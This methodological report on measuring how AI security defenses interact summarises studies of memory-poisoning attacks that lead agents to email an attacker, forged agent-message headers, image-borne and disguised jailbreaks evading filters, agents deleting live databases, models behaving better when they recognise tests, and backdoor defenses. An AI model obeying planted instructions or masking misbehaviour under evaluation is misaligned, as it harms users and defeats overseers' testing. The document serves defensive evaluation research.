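A test can also leave out a combination of defenses without gaining the balance of a fractional design. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested four small servers that imitate chatbot applications. The test counted security problems in five categories from the list of top risks kept by OWASP, a community project on software security. The server with no defenses had 40 problems, the one with a filter for known jailbreak phrases had 25, and the one with usage limits, including a limit on requests per second, had 6. The fourth server had no problems, but it combined the filter and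 the limits with a login for its list of tools and a scrubber for leaked credentials. No server had only the filter and the limits.

No server had only the filter and the limits, so their interaction is unknown. Maiorano acknowledges that the design cannot separate interactions from additive effects, and suggests a full factorial design, or a fractional factorial or Plackett-Burman design for larger stacks.

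Tested separately, the filter removed 15 of the 40 problems and the limits removed 34. These add up to more than 40 because all 15 of the filter's problems also disappeared under the limits. That happened mainly because the test sent requests so quickly that the server rejected many of them, including jailbreaks. When Maiorano sent 60 other attack prompts slowly, the limits blocked none and the filter blocked 6. An attacker who sends requests slowly would therefore get past the limits, so the limits got credit for stopping jailbreaks because of the test's speed.

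The slow test crosses a defense with a change in the attack. The filter blocked 10% of the original prompts but under 2% of the reworded ones, and the undefended server blocked none from either set. Because the baseline didn't change, the whole drop of about 8 points is due to the filter being less effective on reworded prompts.

### A memory attack on nine models

Large experiments often cross defenses with models instead of with each other. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested defenses for agents that keep notes between sessions. The attacker plants a fake compliance memo with instructions to forward all outgoing email to an outside address. In the first session, the agent reads the memo and saves the rule. Two ordinary sessions follow, and in the fourth the user asks for a draft of a project update. In every run counted as a successful attack, the agent sent an email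 to the attacker.

Leong tested nine models in seven arms, six defended and one undefended. Each model ran 40 times per arm with an attack and 40 times without, for 5,040 runs in all. The table shows the ASR for all nine models and for the seven whose results Leong considers reproducible.

| Defense | ASR, nine models | ASR, seven models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Either of two filters on the user's request | 88.9% | 100% |
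| Either of two filters on retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Safety rules in the system's standing instructions | 77.8% | 100% |
| Removing the tool that recalls saved notes | 11.1% | 0% |

The rate with each of the four filters matched the undefended rate, apart from one undefended run that timed out. The filters on the user's request never received the planted document, and the filters on retrieved documents classified it as harmless.

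The small apparent benefit of the safety rules comes entirely from one model, Qwen-3.5-122B, whose ASR fell from 100% to 0%. When Leong later retested that model on a freshly started machine, its undefended ASR was 0% in five runs. The rules may have had an effect in the original setup, but the undefended baseline is too unstable to attribute the reduction to them.

Removing the recall tool lowered the average ASR by 77.5 points, but none of the nine models changed by that amount. The ASR fell to 0% for eight of them and rose from 0% to 100% for the ninth, QwQ-32B. That model refused to send the email when it could recall the rule, but when it couldn't, it found the planted document again and followed its instructions. But in a later test with the same model weights and software version, undefended QwQ-32B sent the email in all ten runs, so the defense could not raise its ASR. Leong could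 not identify what had changed. *NRT-Bench* (2026) also reports a reversal between models, with the same stack of guardrails lowering the ASR on one vendor's model and raising it on another's.

A different cell failed to reproduce in the other direction. With the recall tool removed, Qwen-3-32B sent emails to the attacker in none of the main experiment's 40 runs but in all 40 runs of a follow-up two months later. A further rerun gave 0 out of 7, so the follow-up looks like the exception. Because nearly every cell was either 0 or 40 out of 40, the repeats mostly show that rerunning the same setup gives the same result. Leong puts the effective number of independent observations closer to the number of models than to 5,040.

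These failures led Leong to claim a defense effect only when the undefended result reproduces and the two arms behave alike until the defense can act. Another defense, which strips unauthorized addresses from recalled notes, failed the second requirement. It appeared to cut the ASR from 100% to 0% on one version of GLM-4.7-Flash, but the undefended agent had saved four notes in the first session and the defended agent only one, before the defense had anything to strip. The defended agent also had an extra tool on its list, which might explain the difference, though Leong didn't test this.

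The runs without an attack checked for false alarms and lost work. The scoring recorded no false successes in 2,520 runs, and the agents attempted the ordinary email in every combination of model and defense. However, that email didn't depend on any saved notes, so the test could not show how much removing recall would impair an agent that needs its memory.

The main experiment never combined any of the six defenses, so it doesn't show how any two work together. A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to testing a combination. With no defense, GPT-5.1 sent the email to the attacker in all 50 runs. With the recall tool removed in the last session, it did so in 74 of 99 runs, each time after searching the documents again. With both recall and document search removed, it did so in none of 285 runs.

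Leong didn't test removing search alone. But GPT-5.1 never searched in the last session when it could use recall, so the ASR would probably have stayed near 100%. On that assumption, the reductions in ASR from adding each restriction alone sum to about 25 points, and the increases from removing each from the pair sum to about 175. Both restrictions together reduce the ASR by 100 points. This is more than the sum of their separate reductions because each restriction closes a route that the other leaves open. These figures are rough, since the runs came from different months and used different settings.

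### A label and a forged header

*The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) crosses a defense with an attack designed to defeat it. The attack arrives as a message from another AI agent, and the defense is a label on that message. A weak label describes only how the message was delivered, while a strong label adds a warning not to trust the message or follow instructions in it. The attacker either sends the message unchanged or adds a forged line to make it appear to come directly from the user.

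Han ran each of the four combinations 20 times on every pairing of three agent programs with five models, for 1,200 runs in total. Han measured the breach rate, the share of runs in which the model did not fully refuse, including runs in which the surrounding program later blocked the attack.

| Agent program | Ordinary message, weak → strong label | Forged message, weak → strong label | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
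| Claude Code | 42% → 13% | 49% → 52% | +32 |
| Hermes | 72% → 34% | 71% → 52% | +19 |
| OpenClaw | 69% → 28% | 86% → 23% | −22 |

Averaged over the three programs, forging the header reduces the strong label's advantage by about 10 points. The interaction also appears in Han's statistical model, with an odds ratio of 2.10 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 3.98. But this interaction between label and forgery depends on a third factor, the agent program. Forgery eliminated the strong label's advantage in Claude Code but increased it from 41 points to 63 in OpenClaw, so the average would mislead someone choosing a label for OpenClaw.

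The comparison arm here uses a weak label rather than no label. Han measured unlabeled systems separately, on other days and only with the ordinary message, so the experiment doesn't show how much either label helps against a forged message. Compared with this separate baseline, the weak label lowered the breach rate by 15 points in OpenClaw and 32 in Claude Code. When Han alternated labeled and unlabeled runs within a single day, the reductions were 10 and 17 points, and neither was statistically significant, so timing may have affected the first comparison. The four main combinations also ran one group after another, so changes over time could account for part of the interaction. Randomizing the run order would have prevented this.

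Han's follow-up on memory shows how the choice of scale affects an interaction. In OpenClaw with one model, replacing the weak label with the strong one lowered the breach rate from 55% to 10%. When the agent had a memory of a similar task succeeding, the same change lowered it from 95% to 50%. The strong label is equally effective in both cases if measured in percentage points, since the rate drops by 45 points each time. With the memory, it is less effective by the share of breaches prevented, which is 47% instead of 82%, but more effective by the odds of a breach, which fall by a factor of 19 instead of 11. Each cell has only 20 runs, but the three measures would still give conflicting results in a larger sample with the same rates.

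### When several changes each prevent the harm

The problem of dividing credit among several factors also arises when researchers look for the cause of an accident. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported accidents and attacks involving AI agents. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. The rebuilt version had software tests that wiped the live data, and its matched control ran the same tests on a temporary database. Across 108 rebuilds, five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and at most 1% of control sessions.

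The controls show that the hazard matters, but not why the agent took the harmful step. To find out, the researchers rewound 208 harmful sessions to the first harmful step and had the same model choose again, five times with nothing changed and five times after each of several single edits. One edit removed the task's request for the harmful step, another added a warning, and another repeated a rule in the user's message. They counted an edit as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of equal length did not.

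At least one edit passed this test in 118 sessions, and two or more did in 62. The study sorts the causes into seven types, whose counts add up to 207 because a session can have more than one cause. For example, if an agent causes harm only when the task asks for a dangerous step and nothing warns of the danger, changing either condition prevents the harm, so the removal method gives both full credit. The counts are therefore not shares of a total. The task's request was a cause of 63 accidents, but some of those may also be counted under other causes.

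Single edits can also miss causes. In 42 sessions, the model kept repeating the harmful step and no edit halved the harm. Wang and colleagues classify these as cases in which the model saw the hazard and acted anyway, and they may well be right. But if either of two features is enough to produce the harm, removing only one won't prevent it, so neither will look like a cause. An evaluator could test for this by removing both at once.

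### Training crossed with test recognition

The problem is harder with safety training, because one of the factors is whether the model thinks it is being tested. Models can sometimes recognize a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because its outputs so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

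Suppose a model misbehaves 4% of the time when it recognizes a test and 24% of the time when it doesn't. Before training, it recognizes 20% of tests, so its overall misbehavior rate is 20%. Training raises recognition to 90% and changes nothing else. The measured misbehavior rate falls to 6%, although the model still misbehaves 24% of the time when it doesn't recognize a test.

Training can affect whether a model recognizes that it is being evaluated. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic appeared better at detecting signs of an evaluation. Before crediting safety training with an improvement, an evaluator should therefore compare the trained and untrained models with recognition held low and with it held high. If training helps only when recognition is high, the benefit may not carry over to real use.

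*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) demonstrates two ways to vary a model's recognition that it is being tested. The researchers used 55 prompts that were especially likely to make Qwen3-32B suspect a test and pushed the model's internal activity toward or away from that suspicion, running each prompt 500 times per setting. They also started the model's output with sentences such as "The user is testing me," some describing a test of its abilities and others a test of its safety. The researchers report that viewing the test as one of abilities predicts compliance with harmful requests, so "aware" and "unaware" may be too few levels for this factor.

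These experiments used one model. Attributing an improvement to safety training would require applying the same manipulations to versions of a model from before and after the training, and checking that the manipulations worked. At one strong setting, the manipulated model occasionally talked about evaluation in the wrong sense, claiming that its task was to run an evaluation.

Sorting ordinary transcripts by whether the model mentions a test is a weaker method. A model may suspect a test without saying so, and the prompts that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways from those that don't. More realistic tests help, but the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that some suspicion may be unavoidable because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. Its researchers collected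 records of real deployment tasks to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. When the task itself reveals the test, an evaluator can still vary the environment and compare the trained and untrained models in each version.

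## Estimating how much a defense's effect changed

An evaluator who has all four cells can calculate how much a defense's effect changed. Write U₀ and D₀ for the undefended and defended ASR in the old condition, and U₁ and D₁ for the same rates in the new one. The DiD is then

DiD = (D₁ − U₁) − (D₀ − U₀)

Regrouping the terms gives

DiD = (D₁ − D₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

which is the rise in the defended ASR minus the baseline shift.

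### The same number from a regression

Evaluators often get the DiD from a regression, because the software also supplies a margin of error and can handle extra factors. Each attack scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The variable "defended" is 1 in the defended arm and 0 otherwise, and "new" is 1 in the new condition and 0 otherwise. The regression then fits

success = b₀ + b₁ × defended + b₂ × new + b₃ × defended × new

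| | Old condition | New condition |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | b₀ | b₀ + b₂ |
| Defended | b₀ + b₁ | b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃ |

The regression has four coefficients and fits four cells, so it reproduces the measured rates exactly. For the invented chatbot whose filtered ASR rises from 10% to 30% while its undefended ASR stays at 40%, b₀ is 40%, b₁ is −30 points, b₂ is 0, and the interaction coefficient b₃, which is the DiD, is +20 points.

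The coefficient b₁ is the defense's effect in the old condition only, though it is easy to misread as the overall effect. If the evaluator codes both variables as −½ and +½ instead of 0 and 1, b₁ becomes the average of the defense's effects in the two conditions, here −20 points, and b₃ stays the same.

Economists use the same arithmetic. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) notes that with two groups and two periods, the standard regression gives the same answer as subtracting the averages by hand. In more complicated designs, a single regression can give misleading estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign, so the paper advises estimating each two-by-two comparison separately before averaging. This also makes sense for AI evaluations with many attacks, since a defense may weaken against one attack and improve against another.

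The weights also determine what such an average measures. In Baker and colleagues' main example, California is 4.5% of the states that expanded public health insurance in 2014 but has 27.7% of their working-age adults, so it counts for much more in an average over people than in an average over states. Likewise, an average that counts every attack type equally describes the test set, while one weighted by how often people use each attack describes the risk in use.

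### When DiD needs parallel trends

Most explanations of DiD say it depends on the parallel trends assumption. Whether an AI evaluation needs this assumption depends on whether someone measured all four cells.

To estimate how expanding the insurance program changed adult death rates, Baker and colleagues compare 978 US counties in states that expanded it in 2014 with 1,222 counties in states that had not done so by 2019. Nobody can observe what the first group's 2014 death rate would have been without the expansion, so they estimate it by assuming that it would have changed by the same amount as the second group's. This is called the parallel trends assumption.

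An evaluator who can switch a filter on and off can run the undefended system in both conditions, so the DiD can be measured directly, without any assumption about trends. For the comparison to be fair, both arms must still use the same cases and differ only in whether the filter is on.

The two designs also estimate different things. In the insurance study, neither group has the treatment in the first period, so the DiD estimates the effect of the treatment itself. In the filter experiment, the defended arm has the filter in both conditions, so the DiD estimates how much the filter's effect changed between them.

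Parallel trends become necessary when the evaluator cannot observe the defended system without its defense, as often happens with data from live systems. Suppose two chatbots have no filter in March, when attacks succeed 40% of the time on chatbot A and 10% of the time on chatbot B. B's developer adds a filter in April. In May, the ASR is 60% on A and 18% on B. The filter's estimated effect depends on what "parallel" means:

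| Assumption about B without the filter | B's unfiltered ASR in May | Estimated effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by as many points as A | 30% | −12 points |
| Rises in the same proportion as A | 15% | +3 points |
| Its odds of a successful attack rise in the same proportion as A's | 20% | −2 points |

The same data could mean that the filter helps a lot, helps slightly or does harm. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, study this problem for outcomes such as wages and show that parallel trends hold on every scale essentially only when treatment is as good as random, untreated outcomes are stable over time, or the population is a mixture of these two cases. Their theorem is about transforming each individual's outcome, so it doesn't settle the choice between points and odds for attacks that simply succeed or fail. But randomness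 or stability would remove the disagreement here too. If A's ASR had stayed at 40%, all three assumptions would predict 10% for B. If the developer had assigned the filter to users at random, the two groups would have started at about the same ASR, and all three assumptions would give about the same prediction.

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) says random assignment is the most prominent case in which the scale doesn't matter, but warns that most DiD studies lack random assignment. An impossible prediction can still reveal a bad assumption. When Roth and Sant'Anna applied the condition for parallel trends to hold on every scale to US wages between 2007 and 2015, it implied that a negative share of people earned about $5 to $7 an hour. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent warning would be a predicted ASR below 0% or above 100%.

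### Points, shares and odds

Measuring all four cells removes the need to assume parallel trends, but the evaluator still has to choose a scale. For example, the invented chatbot's undefended ASR might rise from 40% to 60% and its filtered ASR from 10% to 30%.

| Measure of the defense's effect | Old condition | New condition | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended ASR minus undefended ASR | −30 points | −30 points | None |
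| Defended ASR divided by undefended ASR (surviving share) | 25% | 50% | Twice as many get through |
| Defended odds divided by undefended odds (odds ratio) | 0.17 | 0.29 | Weaker |

The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, so an ASR of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 1 means the defense has no effect.

The explanation for the rise in the defended ASR also depends on the measure. If the filter's effect is measured in points, the baseline shift accounts for all 20 points of the rise. The result is different if the effect is measured as the share of attacks that work on the bare model and still get through the filter. Had that share stayed at a quarter, the defended ASR would have risen only to 15%, so the baseline shift accounts for 5 points and a weaker filter for the other 15.

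Measuring effects as ratios instead of differences can reverse the direction of an interaction. In an example from *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014), asbestos exposure raises the risk of lung cancer from 0.11% to 0.67% among non-smokers and from 0.95% to 4.50% among smokers. Asbestos therefore adds more risk for smokers (3.55 percentage points, compared with 0.56 for non-smokers) but multiplies their risk by a smaller factor (4.7, compared with 6.1).

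If two factors both affect the outcome but don't interact in points, they interact in ratios, and vice versa. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that it is relatively uninteresting to say only that there is an interaction on some scale. Similarly, a claim that a defense "weakened" is incomplete without a scale, at least when both ASRs rise. If the defended ASR rises while the undefended ASR stays level or falls, all three measures show a weaker defense.

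### Which scale to report

Points are best for deciding where a defense will prevent the most harm. If a developer can run a slow filter on only one of two equally busy channels, and successful attacks do equal harm on both, the filter should go where it cuts the attack success rate by more points. VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument about asbestos. Removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, even though the risk ratio for asbestos exposure is higher among non-smokers.

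The surviving share is more useful for judging whether a filter has become worse at catching attacks. A filter that blocks a fixed share of otherwise successful attacks will remove more percentage points whenever the baseline rises, even though the filter hasn't improved. But a change in the surviving share doesn't prove that the filter handles any particular attack differently, because the mix of attacks may have changed, so it helps to check which attacks get through.

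Ratios of rates also depend on whether the evaluator counts successful or failed attacks. In the example, the share of attacks that fail goes from 60% in the old condition to 40% in the new one without the filter, and from 90% to 70% with it. The filter therefore multiplies the failure rate by 1.5 in the old condition and by 1.75 in the new one, which makes it seem to have become stronger, while counting successes makes it seem to have become weaker. The odds ratio avoids this problem because counting failures instead of successes only inverts it.

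The odds ratio is convenient for models with many factors, but people often misread it. It is close to the surviving share only when successful attacks are rare. In the example, the odds ratio in the old condition is 0.17, but the surviving share is 25%.

Logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes, can also mislead because it works with the logarithm of the odds. In the example, its interaction coefficient would be about 0.54, which means that the odds ratio has grown by a factor of 1.71. The DiD is still zero, so the coefficient doesn't mean a change of 54 percentage points. Han's figure of 2.10 for message labels and forged headers was also a ratio of odds ratios.

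Medical researchers make this mistake often. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes* reviewed randomized trials in leading medical journals that tested whether a treatment's effect differed between groups. Over 80% of those trials reported the differences only on relative scales and misinterpreted the interaction coefficients. The review recommends reporting differences on both absolute and relative scales, and VanderWeele and Knol also advise evaluating both.

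Evaluators of a defense should choose the main scale before seeing the results and always report the four rates, from which readers can calculate the effect on the other scales. Without those rates, even a large relative change is hard to interpret, such as the rise of more than 200% in a privacy risk that Meng and colleagues report for one safety defense.

### Floors and ceilings

An ASR must lie between 0% and 100%, and rates near either limit can create or hide a change in a defense's effect. Suppose an old attack succeeds against the undefended system in 60% of tries and a new one succeeds in 90%. A filter blocks nine tenths of the successful tries from each attack. The table shows the ASR with one try and with ten independent tries.

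| Attacker's tries | Undefended ASR, old → new | Defended ASR, old → new | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60% → 90% | 6% → 9% | −27 |
| Ten, with at least one success | 100% → 100% | 46% → 61% | +15 |

The filter lets through the same 10% of otherwise successful attacks on every try, but it seems to have become 27 points stronger when measured with one try and 15 points weaker when measured with ten. It seems weaker with ten tries because the undefended ASR is already at its ceiling and can't rise further with the better attack. The results for CASCADE's second filter could be misleading in the same way, since the undefended ASR within the permitted number of queries was 100% for both attacks.

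Psychologists have run into the same problem in studies of the attentional blink, people's tendency to miss the second of two targets that appear in quick succession. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* surveyed experiments on whether a harder first target makes the blink larger. Scores converged near the 100% limit in every experiment that found such an effect, but stayed roughly parallel in those that found none.

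A ceiling can also hide a real difference. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* describes a dispute over whether words about cleanliness make people judge moral wrongs less harshly. A replication found no difference between its groups, and a critic attributed this to the many participants who gave the maximum rating. Other researchers reanalyzed the data and concluded that the ceiling could not explain the result. Such disputes are hard to settle afterward because a maximum rating doesn't show how much higher a participant would have gone.

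Switching to odds does not solve this problem. The odds are zero at 0% and infinite at 100%, so ordinary logistic regression cannot give a finite estimate when a cell has only failures or only successes, as nearly every cell did in Leong's memory experiment. Changing the test is better. If the undefended ASR is near 100%, the evaluator can allow fewer tries, set harder tasks or record how many tries each success took. If the defended ASR is near zero, more tries or stronger attacks may reveal differences that would otherwise be missed.

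### A backdoor defense on a model with no backdoor

A study of backdoor defenses shows that data from all four cells can add to a published result but still leave some questions open. To plant a backdoor, an attacker alters some of a model's training data so that a hidden trigger later controls its output. For example, an image classifier may work normally except when a small patch appears in the picture. Defenses are meant to remove the backdoor by retraining the model or deleting parts of it, but these changes can also damage the model's ordinary performance.

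BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, runs each defense on a poisoned model and reports the remaining ASR and the loss of accuracy on normal images. People tend to attribute the accuracy loss to removing the backdoor. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested this interpretation by running the same defenses on a "never-poisoned twin", a model with the same training recipe and random seed but no working backdoor. The outcome in this comparison is accuracy, not ASR, so higher is better and a positive accuracy loss means that the model got worse.

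In their main test, Xu and colleagues trained eleven pairs of models to sort small photographs into ten classes. The attack, BadNets, poisoned 10% of the training images. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so ten of the 50,000 images in the twins' training data were poisoned. The researchers kept a twin only if its ASR was below 5%. In a separate check with no poisoned images, the twins' losses differed by at most 0.35 points.

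The four cells for one defense, further training on clean images, look like this:

| | Accuracy before defense | Accuracy after defense | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 91.64% | 90.63% | 1.01 |
| Twin | 93.71% | 93.58% | 0.13 |
| Twin minus poisoned model | 2.07 | 2.95 | |

The formulas are:

reported cost = poisoned accuracy before − poisoned accuracy after

twin's loss = twin accuracy before − twin accuracy after

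DiD = reported cost − twin's loss

starting gap = twin accuracy before − poisoned accuracy before

The DiD for this defense is 0.88 points, so it cost the poisoned model 0.88 points more than it cost the twin. The results for all eight defenses, in percentage points, cover only the runs in which the defense removed the backdoor:

| Defense | What it does | Reported cost | Twin's loss | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
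| Fine-tuning | Trains further on clean images | 1.01 | 0.13 | +0.88 |
| NAD | Trains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy | 2.10 | 0.33 | +1.77 |
| ANP | Switches off suspicious units | 6.50 | 2.49 | +4.01 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes the least active units, then retrains | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| SAU | Unlearns adversarial examples | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | Unlearns adversarial examples by another method | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
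| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a suspected trigger and unlearns it | 1.53 | 1.31 | +0.22 |
| ABL | Retrains while unlearning suspected poison | 9.39 | 33.2 | −23.8 |

The twin lost between 0.13 and 5.70 points under seven of the eight defenses, even though it had no backdoor to remove. The eighth, ABL, ruined the twin, apparently because there was no poison to isolate and it unlearned clean data instead. Xu and colleagues treat this as a failure and leave ABL out of their averages. Across the other seven, the average reported loss is 2.34 points and the twin's average loss is 1.98. The average DiD is only 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.98, but it combines clear positive and negative differences.

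The reported effect on accuracy can be misleading. Fine-pruning seems to improve the poisoned model's accuracy slightly, but it lowers the unpoisoned twin's by about a point, so a developer who used it as a precaution on an unpoisoned model could expect to lose accuracy.

Some rows need careful interpretation because a defense can act differently on the two models. Neural Cleanse repairs a model only when its detector flags a backdoor. ANP's settings in BackdoorBench depend on the measured ASR, which a real defender may not know. When the researchers chose the settings without using the ASR, the twin's loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

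### One line in the training schedule

With another attack, WaNet, several defenses seemed to improve the model. Xu and colleagues traced this to how BackdoorBench trains models before applying any defense. Training normally takes large steps at first and smaller ones toward the end. BackdoorBench's WaNet settings schedule the first reduction in step size at round 100 of a 100-round run, so it never takes effect. The attack's original code schedules the same reductions within a much longer run, and BackdoorBench shortened the run without moving them.

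To test this explanation, the researchers ran both attacks under both schedules, changing only the schedule setting. They recorded their predictions before running the swapped versions. Each row of the table gives the accuracy loss averaged across eleven twins and three defenses (fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD). A negative loss means the defenses improved accuracy.

| Attack settings | Training schedule | Twin's accuracy before defense | Twin's loss, in points |
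|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Steps never shrink (original) | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Steps shrink (swapped) | 94.18% | +0.78 |
| BadNets | Steps shrink (original) | 93.71% | +0.50 |
| BadNets | Steps never shrink (swapped) | 91.09% | −2.08 |

Changing the schedule reversed the sign of the loss for both attacks, and 131 of the 132 results had the sign expected from the schedule. This seems to be because each defense brings a model to roughly the same accuracy wherever it started, so a poorly trained model gains accuracy and a well-trained one loses a little. Before the defense, the average accuracy of the twins differed by up to 3.1 points across the four rows. After fine-tuning, it differed by only 0.3 points.

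On the poisoned WaNet models, correcting the schedule moved the reported decrease from −3.07 points to −0.25, so most of the apparent gain disappeared. The DiD moved only from −1.30 to −1.03, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is expected if the schedule affects both models about equally, because the DiD subtracts the effect they share.

BackdoorBench's overall rating makes the problem harder to see because it treats any gain in accuracy as a loss of zero. The researchers also found the schedule problem in papers that rely on the benchmark. The schedule problem mostly doesn't affect comparisons between defenses against the same attack, since those defenses all start from the same poisoned model.

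The main evidence comes from small image classifiers, so the size of these effects may not carry over to language models. The sign reversal did recur with another attack, set of images, type of classifier and toolkit.

### Why the DiD is not the price of removal

Xu and colleagues warn against treating the DiD as the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor, because the poisoned model and its twin start from different accuracies. Suppose a defense brings every model to 93%. A twin that starts at 94% loses 1 point, while a poisoned model that starts at 92% gains 1. The DiD is −2 points, which is the starting gap with its sign reversed and doesn't measure the effect of removing the backdoor.

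Comparing the models only after the defense doesn't solve the problem. Across the seven defenses, the twin ends up 2.42 points ahead on average, compared with a DiD of 0.36. These estimates differ by the starting gap of 2.06 points, and the four cells cannot show how much of that gap to count.

The researchers tried to measure how a gap in starting accuracy by itself affects the DiD. They made clean models less accurate in two ways, by giving some training images wrong labels or by training on fewer images. Neither kind had a backdoor, so by design no accuracy could be lost from removing one. They then applied the same defenses and calculated the DiD between each model and a normally trained twin.

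| How they weakened the clean model | Starting gap | DiD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% wrong labels | 0.38 | −0.28 | −0.63 to +0.08 |
| 3% wrong labels | 1.21 | −0.65 | −1.09 to −0.21 |
| 10% fewer images | 0.38 | +0.01 | −0.40 to +0.42 |
| 25% fewer images | 1.12 | +0.25 | −0.18 to +0.67 |

The DiD was negative for wrong labels, probably because the defenses repaired much of the damage, and near zero or slightly positive for missing data. The positive results could be due to chance, but for the larger gaps the intervals for the two causes don't overlap, so the cause of a gap seems to matter as well as its size.

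Extrapolating to BadNets' gap of 2.06 points would give a DiD of −1.14 from wrong labels and +0.41 from missing data, before any backdoor removal. Subtracting the first figure would attribute 64% of the average reported cost to removal, and subtracting the second would attribute −3%, compared with 15% with no correction. Both are rough extrapolations from two data points each, on a different training setup. Xu and colleagues therefore apply neither correction and conclude that their design does not identify the cost of removal.

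The same caution applies to ASR. Suppose a defense holds the ASR at 5% whatever the attack, while the undefended ASR rises from 40% to 60%. The DiD is −20 points, entirely because the baseline rose. The defense now prevents more successful attacks, but the DiD doesn't show that the defense itself improved.

The measured cells are still useful for practical decisions. Someone who knows that a model is poisoned can use the reported cost, because it is what the defense will do to that model. If the model has only a probability p of being poisoned, the expected loss of accuracy is

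(1 − p) × twin's loss + p × reported cost

In the BadNets results, fine-tuning is a better choice than fine-pruning only if the chance of poisoning is below about 43%. Xu and colleagues found four pairs of defenses on BadNets whose ranking reverses like this as poisoning becomes more likely. However, they ran this test only after their planned ranking test had failed, and no such reversal was statistically significant on WaNet or a third attack. A developer should therefore measure the defenses' effects on their own kind of model before relying on the 43% threshold.

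## Finding out what produced the safe outcome

An evaluator can measure a defense effect precisely without knowing why the attacks failed. Every failed attack counts the same in the ASR, whether a filter blocked it, the model refused it, an agent gave up on the task or the test software crashed. The reason matters if the developer later replaces the model, because a filter that blocked an attack will probably block it again, but the new model may not refuse an attack that the old one refused.

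| What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|
| The filter blocked the attack | Count the responses that match its fixed refusal message |
| The model refused | Count refusals among the prompts that the filter let through, and compare with the undefended arm |
| The model dropped the attacker's text along with content the user needed | Use tasks in which leaving the text out changes the answer |
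| The agent did nothing | Compare how many runs in each arm include any action |
| The system refuses nearly everyone | Send harmless requests through both arms |
| The run failed | Record it as inconclusive, not safe |
| The judge missed the harm | Label a sample from each arm by hand |

### Counting the filter's refusals and the model's

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, worked out how many of a defended system's refusals came from its filter. They put the filter WildGuard in front of two models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. When WildGuard judges a prompt unsafe, the system returns a fixed refusal message and never sends the prompt to the model. No response can be both a block by the filter and a refusal by the model, so an evaluator can count the two separately:

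1. Count the stored responses that exactly match the filter's fixed message. Looser matching would also pick up refusals that the model happened to word in a similar way.
2. Have a judge decide which of the remaining responses are refusals. Zhang and colleagues used the model gpt-5-mini.
3. Divide the filter's blocks by all refusals.

guard share = filter's blocks ÷ (filter's blocks + model's refusals)

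This takes no new runs, so evaluators can also apply it to old experiments if they kept the responses. Zhang and colleagues found that the guard share depended almost entirely on what WildGuard could read.

| What WildGuard read | Blocks per 100 prompts | Model's refusals | Guard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
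| The original request, before the attacker disguised it | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the first setting, the attacker wrote the request plainly in an image and typed only "Answer the question shown in the image." WildGuard reads only text, so it never received the request. In the second, the attacker scattered the request's words through an unfinished computer program or rewrote it in formal logic. Both settings can occur in real use.

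The third setting, in which the filter reads the original request, cannot occur in a real attack, because an attacker who has disguised a request doesn't also send the original. It can arise in a test because benchmarks store both versions together, and the test software can pass the wrong one to the filter. The code of several published tests makes this mistake easy. A results table would still list the same filter, models and judge for all three settings.

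Zhang and colleagues thought of this analysis only after collecting the data, so they wrote down predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations, where the predictions held. They also checked whether WildGuard judged images poorly or could not read them at all. It blocked none of 100 harmful requests in images and none of 200 harmless ones, so its verdict on an image did not depend on the request. In text, it blocked all 100 harmful requests, 13 of 100 ordinary harmless ones and 78 of 100 harmless ones that looked suspicious.

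The guard share works only for defenses that block prompts with a recognizable message. A defense that rewords prompts leaves no message to count, and someone testing another company's service may not know what its filter returns. Hidden vendor filters can also distort the count. Anthropic's filter returned empty responses to 82–93% of the program-style attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the scoring treated these as refusals. An evaluator who added a second filter to that service would wrongly credit the empty responses to the model.

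### Refusals are not the same as harm prevented

Some attacks that a filter blocks would have failed anyway. When the attacker hid requests in a program, WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 prompts to InternVL3, but the ASR fell only from 57% to 48%. If the model's answers to the other 72 prompts didn't change, about 19 of the 28 blocked attacks would have failed without the filter.

The undefended arm is needed to measure harm prevented. This table covers the plainly worded requests:

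| Model and location of request | Guard share | Undefended ASR | ASR with WildGuard | Defense effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, text | 100% | 5% | 0% | −5 |
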